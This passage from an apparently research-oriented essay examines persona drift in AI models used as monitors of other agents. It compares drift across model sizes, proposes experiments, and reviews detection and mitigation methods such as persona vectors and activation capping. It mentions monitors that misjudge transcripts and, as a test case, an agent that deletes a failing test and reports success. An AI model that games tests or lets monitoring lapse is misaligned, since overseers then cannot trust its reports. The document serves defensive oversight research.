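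This recovery doesn't rule out drift, because the extraction prompts also gave the model a new role, such as a log parser, and a new role might restore a persona that had shifted. But the errors fit poorly with the most natural version of the drift hypothesis, in which the monitor absorbs the agent's outlook. Such a monitor should trust the agent more, but these monitors gave harmless transcripts high scores. The inserted searches of emails and files also contain little that would suggest a different character.

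Yang and colleagues' monitors wrote out their reasoning before giving each score. Comparing the tone of that writing across the six length groups would be an easy way to look for drift, and wouldn't require running the monitors again if the researchers kept the responses.

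## Are weaker models more exposed to drift than stronger ones?

Developers often choose a small model as a monitor because it is cheap and unlikely to scheme, so it would be a problem if small models drifted more than stronger ones. Drifting more could mean drifting on more transcripts, drifting further each time, or losing more accuracy when drift occurs.

The most detailed comparison between models uses a measure that combines the first two. Ding and colleagues calculate a *drift gap*, which is a model's score after neutral filler minus its score after a real coding session of equal length. The score runs from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant), and another model assigns it by reading answers to questions such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" If the score falls by s points on a share p of transcripts and stays the same on the rest, then

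average gap = p × s

A gap of 0.6 could mean that the model drops from 3 to 0 on 20% of transcripts, or that it drops by one point on 60% of them. In the first case, the model would work normally as a monitor most of the time but occasionally behave very strangely.

Accuracy is a separate matter. If A₀ is a monitor's accuracy when its persona holds and A₁ its accuracy when it has drifted, the loss is

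L = p × (A₀ − A₁)

Suppose a weak monitor drifts on 10% of transcripts and its accuracy on those falls from 80% to 50%, while a strong monitor drifts on 40% and its accuracy on those falls from 95% to 90%. The strong monitor drifts four times as often, but it loses 2 points of overall accuracy and the weak one loses 3.

### Why weak models might drift more

*Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tested models on personalised writing and privacy tasks and found that performance fell as contexts grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, especially for smaller models. Models tended to miss a requirement in short contexts, and more often produced badly structured or invented material in long ones.

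If poor use of context caused persona drift, a small model's drift should keep growing as the session gets longer, but it doesn't seem to. Ding and colleagues measured the drift gap of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, at eight points early in a session. The gap was 0.24 after one step, which was indistinguishable from zero, then 0.64 after five steps and 0.80 after 25. It then varied between 0.60 and 1.08 up to step 1,500, with no clear trend. Haiku can surely keep track of five steps, so running out of usable context probably didn't cause the drift. Poor use of context is therefore a weak reason to expect persona drift in a small monitor, though it is a good reason to expect wrong verdicts.

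Small monitors may also be more likely to forget that their job is to judge, but this might not change their default persona. Leins and colleagues cite research in which models that forgot a user's constraints went back to their default way of responding. If monitors do the same, small ones should stop giving verdicts more often than large ones but still answer unrelated questions in their normal manner.

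The third argument is that weak models are worse at tracking who is speaking, so they are more likely to confuse the agent's words with their own and continue in the agent's voice. If so, quotation marks, labels and other signs of authorship should help small models more than large ones, or small models should fail to use them at all. Luo and Laban found that clearer labels reduced drift, but they tested only three models and didn't compare sizes within a family. This argument seems the most plausible of those for weak models drifting more, but nobody appears to have tested it.

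Finally, a stronger agent's transcript may be unlike anything in the weak model's training data. It isn't obvious whether this should increase or reduce drift. An unfamiliar context might disrupt the default persona, but a model can hardly imitate a manner that it doesn't recognise. Ding and colleagues give the second explanation for Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, whose answers became slightly *more* like the Assistant's after a long coding session in which Claude had been the assistant. They suggest that the model doesn't share Claude's personal way of talking and became terser in response. The shift was only 0.15 points, so their explanation is a guess about a small effect.

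### Why weak models might absorb less

A model has to pick up a character from its context before it can drift towards that character, and larger models are generally better at learning from context. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B adopted a persona after far fewer examples than the 8B version did.

*Persona Lenses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images as well as text. It measured how much prompting a model with a persona with or without an interest in a subject changed the model's treatment of web pages. From the 4B to the 32B model, the effect rose from 0.076 to 0.296 for sports, from 0.039 to 0.196 for fashion and from 0.019 to 0.308 for finance. But about 70% of the 32B model's effect disappeared on copies of the pages without topic names, so much of it may have come from matching words in the persona to words on the page.

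Some support also comes from models that only read. In Geng and colleagues' study, the two open models changed fewer of their opinions after reading than the four closed ones did, though the models differ in much besides capability.

The argument's weakness is that it treats all learning from context as the same. In *Persona Lenses*, the prompt assigned the persona, so the model was right to adopt it. A monitor has no such instruction. A strong model may be better at recognising the agent's character, but it may also be better at recognising that the character belongs to somebody else, which should protect it from drift. The argument implies that large models will drift more when the context presents a persona as their own, but it has much less bearing on quoted transcripts.

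### What happened in real coding sessions

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on the same long coding session, which originally involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six of the developers have both a smaller and a larger model to compare. The table gives each model's score after filler, its score after the real session, and the drift gap. Because of rounding, the gap can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two scores.

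| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 2.23 → 1.40 (+0.83) | Opus 4.1: 0.88 → 0.93 (−0.05) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 2.63 → 1.98 (+0.65) | GPT-5: 2.37 → 2.08 (+0.28) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.22 → 1.78 (+0.43) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.73 → 1.35 (+0.38) |
| Cohere | Command R7B: 2.35 → 2.50 (−0.15) | Command A: 2.82 → 2.35 (+0.47) |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 2.75 → 2.48 (+0.27) | Mistral Large: 2.20 → 1.70 (+0.50) |
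| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano 30B: 1.33 → 1.00 (+0.33) | Nemotron Super 120B: 2.53 → 1.70 (+0.83) |

The smaller model drifted more in three pairs and the larger one in the other three. Nvidia's mid-sized model, with 49 billion parameters, has a gap of 0.25, which is smaller than the gaps of Nvidia's smaller and larger models.

The contrast between Haiku and Opus 4.1 is misleading, though it looks like the best evidence that weak models drift more. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after meaningless filler, so its score could hardly fall further. After the real session, Haiku's answers were still closer to the Assistant's manner than Opus's were. Comparing the share of its filler score that each model lost is fairer to models that start low. By that measure, Gemini Pro drifts slightly more than Flash (22% against 19%), and the count becomes two pairs to four.

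Whether a model reasons before answering doesn't predict the gap either. Among the models that Ding and colleagues measured at 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.05 to +0.83 for reasoning models and from −0.15 to +0.65 for the others. The developer also doesn't predict the gap, since Anthropic's models alone cover nearly that whole range.

Newer models make the relationship between strength and drift even less consistent. In July 2026, four models run on ten sessions had average gaps of 0.62 for Haiku 4.5, 0.49 for GPT-5.5, 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. Among the Anthropic models in that group, drift fell with each step up in size. But in September, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01, with a positive gap in only four of ten sessions.

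From one version to the next, drift rose sharply in Anthropic's Opus line and nearly disappeared in OpenAI's. Both new models are more capable than the ones they replaced, so capability can't explain why drift changed in opposite directions. Differences in training are the most likely cause, though the study has no data on how the developers trained the models.

These scores also depend on the model that assigns them. When five different models scored the same corpus of sessions, they disagreed on whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all on average, with gaps from −0.12 to +0.17. But all five ranked Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

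Each model received another model's session as the conversation so far rather than as a quotation, which makes it easier to take on that model's manner. Haiku's session came from a stronger model in the same family. A weak monitor also reads a stronger model's transcript, but it reads it as quoted text.

### Two studies of size with opposite results

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest study that set out to compare model sizes, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or before. Two copies of a model discussed 36 personal questions on topics such as friendship and regret. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with 40 subscales in total. A subscale counted as stable if the statistical tests found no significant change.

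| Family | Stable subscales, smallest to largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B), 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B), 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen2 | 20 (7B), 16 (72B) |

Choi and colleagues concluded that larger models drift more, and their reading of the conversations gives a reason. The small models often declined to answer personally because they were an AI, or explained the concept in the question. The large ones invented childhoods, regrets and embarrassing memories, which then stayed in the context. A monitor doesn't have to answer personal questions, so it would have few occasions to invent a biography like this.

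A test can fail to find a significant change because nothing changed or because the answers were too noisy to show it. Small models give noisier answers, so some of their apparent stability may come from noise.

The evidence for that noise comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), which gave models personality questionnaires up to 250 times with the questions reordered or reworded. Larger models answered more consistently, but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 on a five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a similar improvement with size in Flan-PaLM, an older model family.

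When earlier questions and answers stayed in the context, answers became more variable in the 19 models under 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. This may be good evidence that small models are more easily disturbed by context, but the larger group had only four models, and the context contained only questionnaire items and the model's own ratings. Tosato and colleagues also point out that large models tend to give extreme ratings, which leaves less room for variation.

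More importantly, the study measured how widely answers varied, not whether they shifted in a particular direction. Suppose a model always answers 3 in a new conversation. If its answers range from 1 to 5 after a long one, it has become erratic, though its average may still be 3. If it always answers 5 after a long one, its answer has changed but is just as consistent. In a monitor, the first kind of change would cause occasional odd reports, and the second would cause a steady bias. Small models seem more prone to the first, but the results don't establish which models are more prone to the second.

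Both studies also rely on models' self-reports, which can miss changes in behavior. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models with strongly marked personas were almost the same at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points on average, depending on the prompt's format.

### Which models lose more when they drift

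A model's manner and its performance can change by very different amounts. Ding and colleagues told four Claude models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. After real sessions, Haiku 4.5 followed this format 53 percentage points less often than after filler, and Opus 4.1 only 18 points less often. But the typical reply from Opus, whose manner supposedly didn't drift at all, was 7 to 10 times as long as after filler, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 times for Haiku. Which model did worse depends on whether broken formats or long replies matter more.

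*DRIFTLENS* (2026) suggests that a model's reasoning can also change a lot while its answer stays plausible, although the change it measured isn't persona drift. It added remembered facts about the user, such as a disability or an occupation, to the contexts of four models, including the small Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every model, these facts changed the reasoning more than irrelevant noise did. The final answers often remained plausible, but people found them less helpful.

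In Cheng and colleagues' tests, incorrect solutions hurt GPT-OSS-20B badly on hard problems but barely affected GPT-5. This is the best reason to expect weak models to lose more accuracy. A strong model has enough ability to work out the right answer even if the context biases it towards a wrong one. The same seems likely to hold for a monitor whose persona has shifted, but there is no direct evidence.

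A model's performance in one role also doesn't predict its performance in another. GPT-5-mini recovered well when it took over from an agent that had strayed from its goal, but its manner shifted more than GPT-5's in the coding session. Haiku drifted strongly in the same session, yet when it monitored payment agents, its refusals were typical of the Assistant.

### An experiment that could settle it

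No published study appears to have compared persona drift across the sizes of one model family as they read another agent's work. Such a study could use freely available models such as Qwen3, which comes in 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B versions. Repeating it with a second family, such as Gemma 3, would show whether the results are specific to Qwen3. All the models would read the same transcripts of a stronger agent, presented as quotations and short enough to fit the smallest model's context window.

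Half of the transcripts would contain a known violation and half would be matched harmless versions. The violations need to be fairly easy to find. If the smallest model starts at 55% balanced accuracy, it can lose only 5 points before it is guessing, and that small drop will look like robustness.

After each transcript, the researchers would make two copies of the context. The monitor would give its verdict in one and answer an unrelated question in the other, so that neither response could influence the other. The verdict should be a single fixed word. Ding and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6's replies kept their normal length when the prompt demanded exactly one word, even after a session that made its freer replies 14 times as long. A one-word verdict therefore prevents wordiness from being counted as a mistake. A change in the monitor's manner could still appear in its answer to the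 unrelated question.

The control text can itself change a model's behaviour. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) initially reported that an agent's behaviour had drifted at around 143,000 and 259,000 tokens, then found that the repetitive padding had caused the effect. Varied filler may also affect the model. In one of Ding and colleagues' checks, the drift gap was 0.20 between real sessions and filler, but 0.68 between real sessions and an empty context, so the filler alone had produced a good part of the shift. The experiment should include both comparisons.

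It also needs many more answers than a quick pilot would collect. With five answers per condition and GPT-5 as the judge, Ding and colleagues got a gap of −0.20 for Haiku, which became +0.82 with 125. DeepSeek V3 went from −1.00 to +0.54 in the same way. Comparing the gaps of two model sizes involves four averages, since each model has a score after the transcript and another after filler. If individual scores vary by about one point, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is

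SE = √(4/n) = 2/√n

where n is the number of answers behind each average. With 25 answers it is 0.4, which is larger than many of the differences between models in the table above. Getting the 95% margin of error down to 0.3 takes about 170 answers, and more if many of them follow the same transcript.

Even large drops in both persona score and accuracy wouldn't prove that persona drift caused the errors, because a long transcript could cause both. Each transcript should therefore come in two versions with the same actions, results and excuses, one with the agent's lively messages and one with those messages rewritten in flat, impersonal prose. Since both versions contain the same evidence for the right verdict, the agent's character is probably responsible if only the lively version changes the monitor's manner and makes its verdicts worse.

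Weak models would be more exposed in the first two senses if both the share of transcripts with drift and the average amount of drift fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest, in both families. A steady rise would support the opposite view, that weak models absorb less. If the results rise and fall unevenly, as they do in the coding sessions, model size predicts drift poorly, and a developer would have to test each candidate monitor separately.

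Even if small models drift no more often than large ones, they might lose much more accuracy on the lively transcripts than on the flat ones, which would make them the riskier monitors. If they did equally badly on both versions, the agent's manner wouldn't be hurting their accuracy, and a developer would do better to shorten the transcript or pay for a more capable monitor.

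## How could drift in a monitor be detected?

A developer running a monitor in deployment sees its verdicts but usually doesn't know which are right. To notice drift, the developer has to look at something else, such as the monitor's activations, the text it received, or its answers to questions that the developer knows how it usually answers.

### Questions for a copy of the monitor

The simplest check is to ask a temporary copy of the monitor an unrelated question after it has read a transcript, then compare the answer with answers given after reading neutral filler text.

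Whether a check detects drift depends heavily on the questions it asks. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models for facts, such as the product of 7 and 8 or the capital of France, after a real coding session. The drift gap was exactly zero for 21 of them, and a missing score explains the exception. Questions about the model's preferences and experiences produced the large gaps, so a check that tests only factual recall would miss this kind of drift.

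The wording could also create the effect it is meant to measure. Before each question, Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding task aside, which might invite a more personal answer. When they removed this line for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was still 1.18 points on the 0-to-3 scale, so the line wasn't responsible for the drift.

A program can score answers without using another model. Ding and colleagues used one alongside a judging model to measure six features of each answer, including its length, hedges such as "as an AI" and phrases such as "I prefer". The main pattern in these measurements broadly matched the judging model's scores. A fixed program applies the same standards every time, but these word lists would probably miss impatience that a monitor had picked up from an agent.

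Answers about favourite programming languages are also weak evidence of how well a monitor judges. The developer could instead ask the copy to judge a short case with a known answer, such as an agent that deletes a failing test and reports success. If the copy accepts the agent's behaviour after some transcripts but never after filler, those transcripts have probably changed its standard. This version of the check appears untested.

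### Transcripts with known verdicts

A developer can also mix transcripts with known right verdicts into the monitor's ordinary work and count its errors. The following example is illustrative. Suppose a monitor is normally right about 95% of these transcripts, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 80%. If the transcripts are independent, the number of errors X among n of them follows the binomial distribution:

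P(X = k) = C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from n, and q is the error rate, which is 0.05 normally and 0.20 after the fall. The exact binomial test raises an alarm if the monitor makes m or more errors. The developer chooses m so that a monitor with the normal error rate rarely makes that many, then looks for the smallest n that gives enough *power*, the probability of detecting a real fall.

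| Highest accepted false-alarm rate | Required power | Known transcripts needed | Errors that raise an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 27 | 4 |
| 5% | 90% | 38 | 5 |
| 1% | 80% | 44 | 7 |
| 1% | 90% | 57 | 8 |

With 27 transcripts and an alarm at four errors, the false-alarm rate is 4.4% and the power is 82%. With 26 transcripts, the power is just below 80%.

Smaller falls in accuracy take many more transcripts to detect. Noticing a fall from 95% to 90% takes more than 150 transcripts, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Persona drift on one transcript in ten would cause a fall of about this size if the monitor guessed on those transcripts.

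If only 5% of the known transcripts are bad, a monitor that approves everything scores 95%, so the developer should count missed violations and false accusations separately. In the easiest case above, that requires about 27 bad transcripts and 27 good ones.

This test is valid when it is run once on a number of transcripts fixed in advance, but developers usually want to check for drift continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of repeating a statistical test on recent results after every new observation. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

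Li's alternative treats the evidence as winnings from a bet. In a simple version of the example above, the developer starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 (about 0.84) after each right verdict and by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each error. An alarm is raised when the capital reaches 20. If accuracy is still 95%, the bet is fair because the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4 = 1. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. Three errors at the start bring the capital to 64 and raise an alarm. If accuracy is 80% from the start, the alarm takes somewhat more than 20 transcripts on average.

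Li used a fixed set of human-labelled items to track a model that scored a product's answers. Because the items and labels never changed, a lasting shift in the items' scores had to come from the judging model. In all 60 runs, the method detected that another model had silently replaced the judge. A similar set could help determine whether a monitor is flagging fewer transcripts because the agents are behaving better or because the monitor has become more lenient.

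However, Li's judge changed because its model or instructions changed, whereas persona drift comes from the context. If a monitor reads every transcript in a new context, testing it on a short, ordinary transcript won't show how a long, adversarial one affects it. The known transcripts have to be about as long and unusual as the real ones, which makes labeling them a lot of work. Planting a violation in a copy of a real transcript takes less work, but planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones.

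### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to single traits, such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues used similar methods to build the Assistant Axis, but persona vectors could also show how a persona has changed, such as whether it has become more deferential or more hostile.

To extract a vector, researchers write instructions that tell the model to show a trait and others that tell it not to, then ask the same questions under both. For the trait "evil", one of the questions used by Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Another model can rate how strongly each answer shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only pairs in which the answer meant to show the trait scores at least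 50 out of 100 and the other scores below 50. The researchers then average the activations over each answer's tokens and subtract:

v = (mean activation of answers with the trait) − (mean activation of answers without it)

Projecting a new activation onto v gives a score for the trait, in the same way as for the Assistant Axis.

Chen and colleagues also found that the projection at the end of the prompt predicted how strongly the answer would express the trait. This suggests a way to check a monitor before it gives a verdict. The developer would run the transcript and the request for a verdict through the monitor, record the activation at the last token, and compare its projections with those from ordinary transcripts. If a projection fell far outside the normal range, a person or another monitor could take over before anyone relied on the verdict.

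The check requires access to the monitor's activations. Outside users don't have this for most commercial models, but many small monitors are open models. The check would add very little computation, since the monitor has to process the transcript anyway.

Later studies support parts of this plan. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's projection onto an "evil" vector rose steadily with the evil it expressed, though the activations came from the answers themselves. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found a roughly linear relationship between projections and the level of a trait that a system prompt asked for. But a transcript that makes a monitor slightly too trusting may shift its projection much less than a prompt that openly asks for sycophancy, which would make the drift harder to detect.

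Small numerical differences between computers are probably not a serious obstacle. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. For probes that read the prompt, changes in batch size and numerical precision between training and deployment were harmless.

### Where internal readings fail

Safety training can prevent researchers from extracting a vector. When Zeng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to be evil, it refused, so they had no positive examples to average. They recovered a usable vector from a modified, more compliant version of the model. This may be possible for other monitors, but it requires a less safe version of the same model.

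Each monitor also needs its own calibration. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits for agents, including "ethical" and "context-aware", were already strong by default. They only tried to strengthen traits, so it's unclear whether the vectors would register a default trait becoming weaker. This matters because a monitor may be more likely to become less careful than to become evil.

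A larger concern is that researchers usually extract persona vectors from answers to short questions. Lampinen and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal direction can change during a conversation, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations with many turns. Even a modest change of material can affect how well a probe works. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an area under the curve of only 0.63 on another, where 0.5 is chance. A different way of representing the activations raised this to 0.75.

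Some probes are more robust. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had mixed up which obligation belonged to which entity. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. With two changes at once, it kept its advantage in five. These changes are small compared with going from a single question to a transcript of 300,000 tokens, so the developer should set the normal range using long, ordinary transcripts.

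### Comparing the input with reference texts

Developers who can't see a model's activations can still analyse text. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents that compares users' prompts with short reference sentences. These sentences describe either good practice, such as checking a live website after an update, or mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file. Wang uses "persona drift" broadly, to include agents that forget a user's constraints or repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out.

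The detector turns the prompt and the reference sentences into embeddings. It then calculates

score = (mean similarity to the 3 closest good sentences) − (mean similarity to the 3 closest bad sentences)

The means can give some sentences more weight than others. Suppose all have equal weight, the closest good sentences have similarities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42 to the prompt, and the closest bad ones have 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. The score is then 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, which raises an alarm because it is below the threshold of −0.032. A similarity of at least 0.538 to any single bad sentence also raises an alarm.

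The detector's area under the curve was 0.92 on 100 invented prompts, half good and half bad. This figure is too favourable because Wang had added ten bad sentences based on prompts that the detector had got wrong. Before that, the area was 0.84. The paper's abstract reports 0.83 on real prompts that were not used in the tuning. That figure is provisional because the section on that test lists its results as still to come, and because another model supplied the labels.

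More importantly, all these figures measure how well the detector classifies prompts. The score depends only on the prompt and the reference sentences, so a prompt gets the same score on the first turn of a session and on the thousandth, even if the model has changed in between. Wang acknowledges that measuring activations can reveal drift when the prompt looks harmless.

This limitation is worse for a monitor, whose instructions may be identical for every transcript. Scoring the instructions would then always give the same result, and scoring the transcript would mostly measure what the agent and its users wrote. The detector also wasn't designed for transcripts. The real test prompts had at most 200 characters, and Wang estimates that about 80% of the false alarms in everyday use were caused by automatic system messages, which fill many agents' transcripts.

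Comparing texts may still help the developer select transcripts to check more closely, such as those with a lot of role-play or distress. To look for drift itself, the developer would have to embed the monitor's output, as Luo and Laban did with their simulated clients.

### When internal and behavioural measures disagree

Internal and behavioural checks may not detect the same thing. Ding and colleagues found that a real coding session moved Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. They steered it back by adding up to 1.5 times the missing amount at one layer. The projection recovered, but the score for the model's manner fell by 0.24 points.

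The fall could be noise, since Ding and colleagues tested one model at four steering strengths, including zero. The lack of any recovery is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Steering might have worked at another layer, or it might have damaged the answers in some other way, which is hard to rule out because Ding and colleagues did not check fluency separately. The two papers may also have measured different behaviour. Lu and colleagues' steering changed whether models took on new identities, whereas Ding and colleagues' questions mostly measure whether a model states preferences.

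This result weakens the case for remedies more than the case for detectors. A projection can be a useful warning sign without controlling the behaviour, as long as the two change together across many transcripts. No published study appears to have checked whether they do in monitors.

Results are also mixed in studies that compare steering with personality questionnaires. In *PERSONA* (2026), stronger steering changed questionnaire scores almost in proportion for most traits, with correlations above 0.9. But *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), which built vectors for individual people, found that steering a trait up lowered its questionnaire score in the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes such vectors as summaries of a model's representations that omit much of the mechanism, so exceptions like this aren't surprising. A developer should record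 both kinds of measurement on the same transcripts before relying on either alone.

### Acting on an alarm

The judge, the model that scores the monitor's answers, can also change. It reads only a short answer, so a long transcript shouldn't affect it directly, but its provider may update it without notice. Different judges also disagree about how much a model has drifted. The developer can keep a fixed set of answers that people have scored and have the judge score them again at intervals, as Li does.

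Even a correct alarm is useful only if it leads to a suitable response. In an experiment by Leins and colleagues, using measurements only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule. Drift fell most when the measurements determined what the reminder said. Warning the model that an alarm has gone off may not help much either. When Wang added the detector's warnings to 20 risky prompts for six models, the average safety score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. Resistance to invented earlier agreements, one of the four behaviours tested, improved significantly, but four independent tests have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

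A drift alarm also doesn't show that the monitor's verdict was wrong. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts and drifts on 100 of them. It gives wrong verdicts on about 20% of those and 5% of the rest, or 65 in total. A fairly good detector flags 80 of the 100 transcripts with drift and 45 of the other 900. If the detector is no more likely to flag wrong verdicts than right ones within each group, about 107 of the 125 flagged verdicts are right. The detector doesn't flag about 47 of the 65 wrong verdicts, mostly because the monitor made them without drifting.

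## How could drift in a monitor be limited?

Developers can try to limit persona drift in a monitor by intervening in its activations, adding to its context, or giving it less of the transcript to read. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models that were holding a conversation or continuing a session.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which corrects a model's position on the Assistant Axis only when it falls below a set minimum. At each chosen layer, the activation h becomes

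h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length 1; ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v; and τ is the minimum allowed projection. If the projection is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

In the earlier example with two-number activations, scaling the axis (4, −3) to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), and the Assistant's average, (6, 2), projects to 3.6. Suppose τ is 3.5. A reply with the activation (3, 4) projects to 0, so the formula adds 3.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.8, −2.1). The result, (5.8, 1.9), projects to 3.5 and is very close to the Assistant's average. A reply at (6, 8) also projects to 0 and gets the same correction, but ends up at (8.8, 5.9), still far from the Assistant. Capping changes activations only along the axis, so it doesn't affect most of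 the difference between an angel and a demon.

To choose τ, the researchers looked at the projections of 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves or in a role. Of the four percentiles they tried, the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving the models' abilities. The average Assistant reply also lies at about the 25th percentile, so they presumably counted from the Assistant end. Many ordinary replies therefore fall slightly below the minimum, and capping shifts those a little too.

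Capping worked only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so a new test would probably show a somewhat smaller benefit. A quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still worked with capping, because they worked so often without it.

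The researchers also replayed some of their worst conversations with capping on. Qwen stopped encouraging a user who believed he was awakening an AI, and Llama treated another user's suicidal messages as a sign of serious distress. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or steered them towards legal alternatives.

Capping a monitor requires access to its activations, which outside users don't have for most commercial models. Lu and colleagues report capping results for only two models, neither of which reasoned before answering. They report no test of a monitor's verdicts, and none of their four benchmarks involves reading a long transcript. Ding and colleagues' steering at layer 32 didn't restore Qwen's usual manner, but capping eight later layers might. Capping would not help a monitor that has begun to assist with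 the code instead of judging it, because both roles lie near the Assistant end.

### Reminders

Adding a reminder to a prompt doesn't require access to the model's activations. Ding and colleagues tested one such reminder, an exchange of about 78 tokens that they call an anchor, which they placed between a coding session and the test question. In it, a user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then asks for a single command with no introduction. Scripted replies show the model complying. The table gives the average manner score, out of 3, for Claude Sonnet 5 after ten real sessions.

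| Text added to the session | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An exchange of the same structure on an unrelated subject (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, once before the session and once after it | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges, which serve as placebos, raised the score by about half a point, so any orderly interruption produces some of the anchor's effect. The anchor's content added another 0.75 to 1 point but made almost no difference to output format. Sonnet 5 met four strict formats, such as a table with fixed columns, 82% of the time with nothing added, 90% with the anchor and 89% with a placebo about converting units.

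The scores make the anchor's effect on manner look better than it is. The test questions are about the model's favourite programming language and the code it finds most beautiful, and the anchor states that the model has no such preferences. A model can therefore score well by following that instruction, even if its persona has drifted. The anchor also makes the model stricter than its default. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 after a real session with the anchor, but only 1.47 after meaningless filler, which is the closest measure of its normal manner at that length.

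Ding and colleagues also tested the two halves of the anchor separately, and each half repaired only what it covered. The statement about preferences alone raised the score for manner to about 3, but only about 30% of replies kept to the required format. With the demonstration alone, about 95% of replies kept to the format, but manner did not improve. A reminder for a monitor should therefore be about judging, and could restate what counts as a violation and show one correct verdict on a short case. A test of the reminder would also need a placebo, since a neutral interruption might work equally well.

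The anchor worked slightly better in a user's message than in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points across four Claude models. A monitor that reads once and then answers could be given its reminder just before the request for a verdict. That placement doesn't fix every problem. Yang and colleagues repeated the request after the transcript, and their monitors still gave harmless transcripts high scores.

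### When to remind, and of what

Leins and colleagues compared the timing and the content of reminders in September 2026. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. The total started at about 27, and a fall meant that the model was drifting out of character.

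| Reminder | Timing | Final total | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences | Three set points | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences | When the total had moved too far | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full character description | Three set points | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full character description | When the total had moved too far | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | When the total had moved too far | 18.9 | 87% |

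Waiting for a measured change gave no reliable advantage, and conversations timed this way typically received four or five fixed reminders, compared with three on the schedule. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than asking the model to remember it.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the method was judged on the same ratings it was trying to correct. The model that wrote the new instructions received a table of the 18 symptoms with their target and current ratings. A developer could do something similar, for example by noticing that a monitor has stopped mentioning deleted tests and reminding it to mention them, but would then have to check that its other judgements had improved as well.

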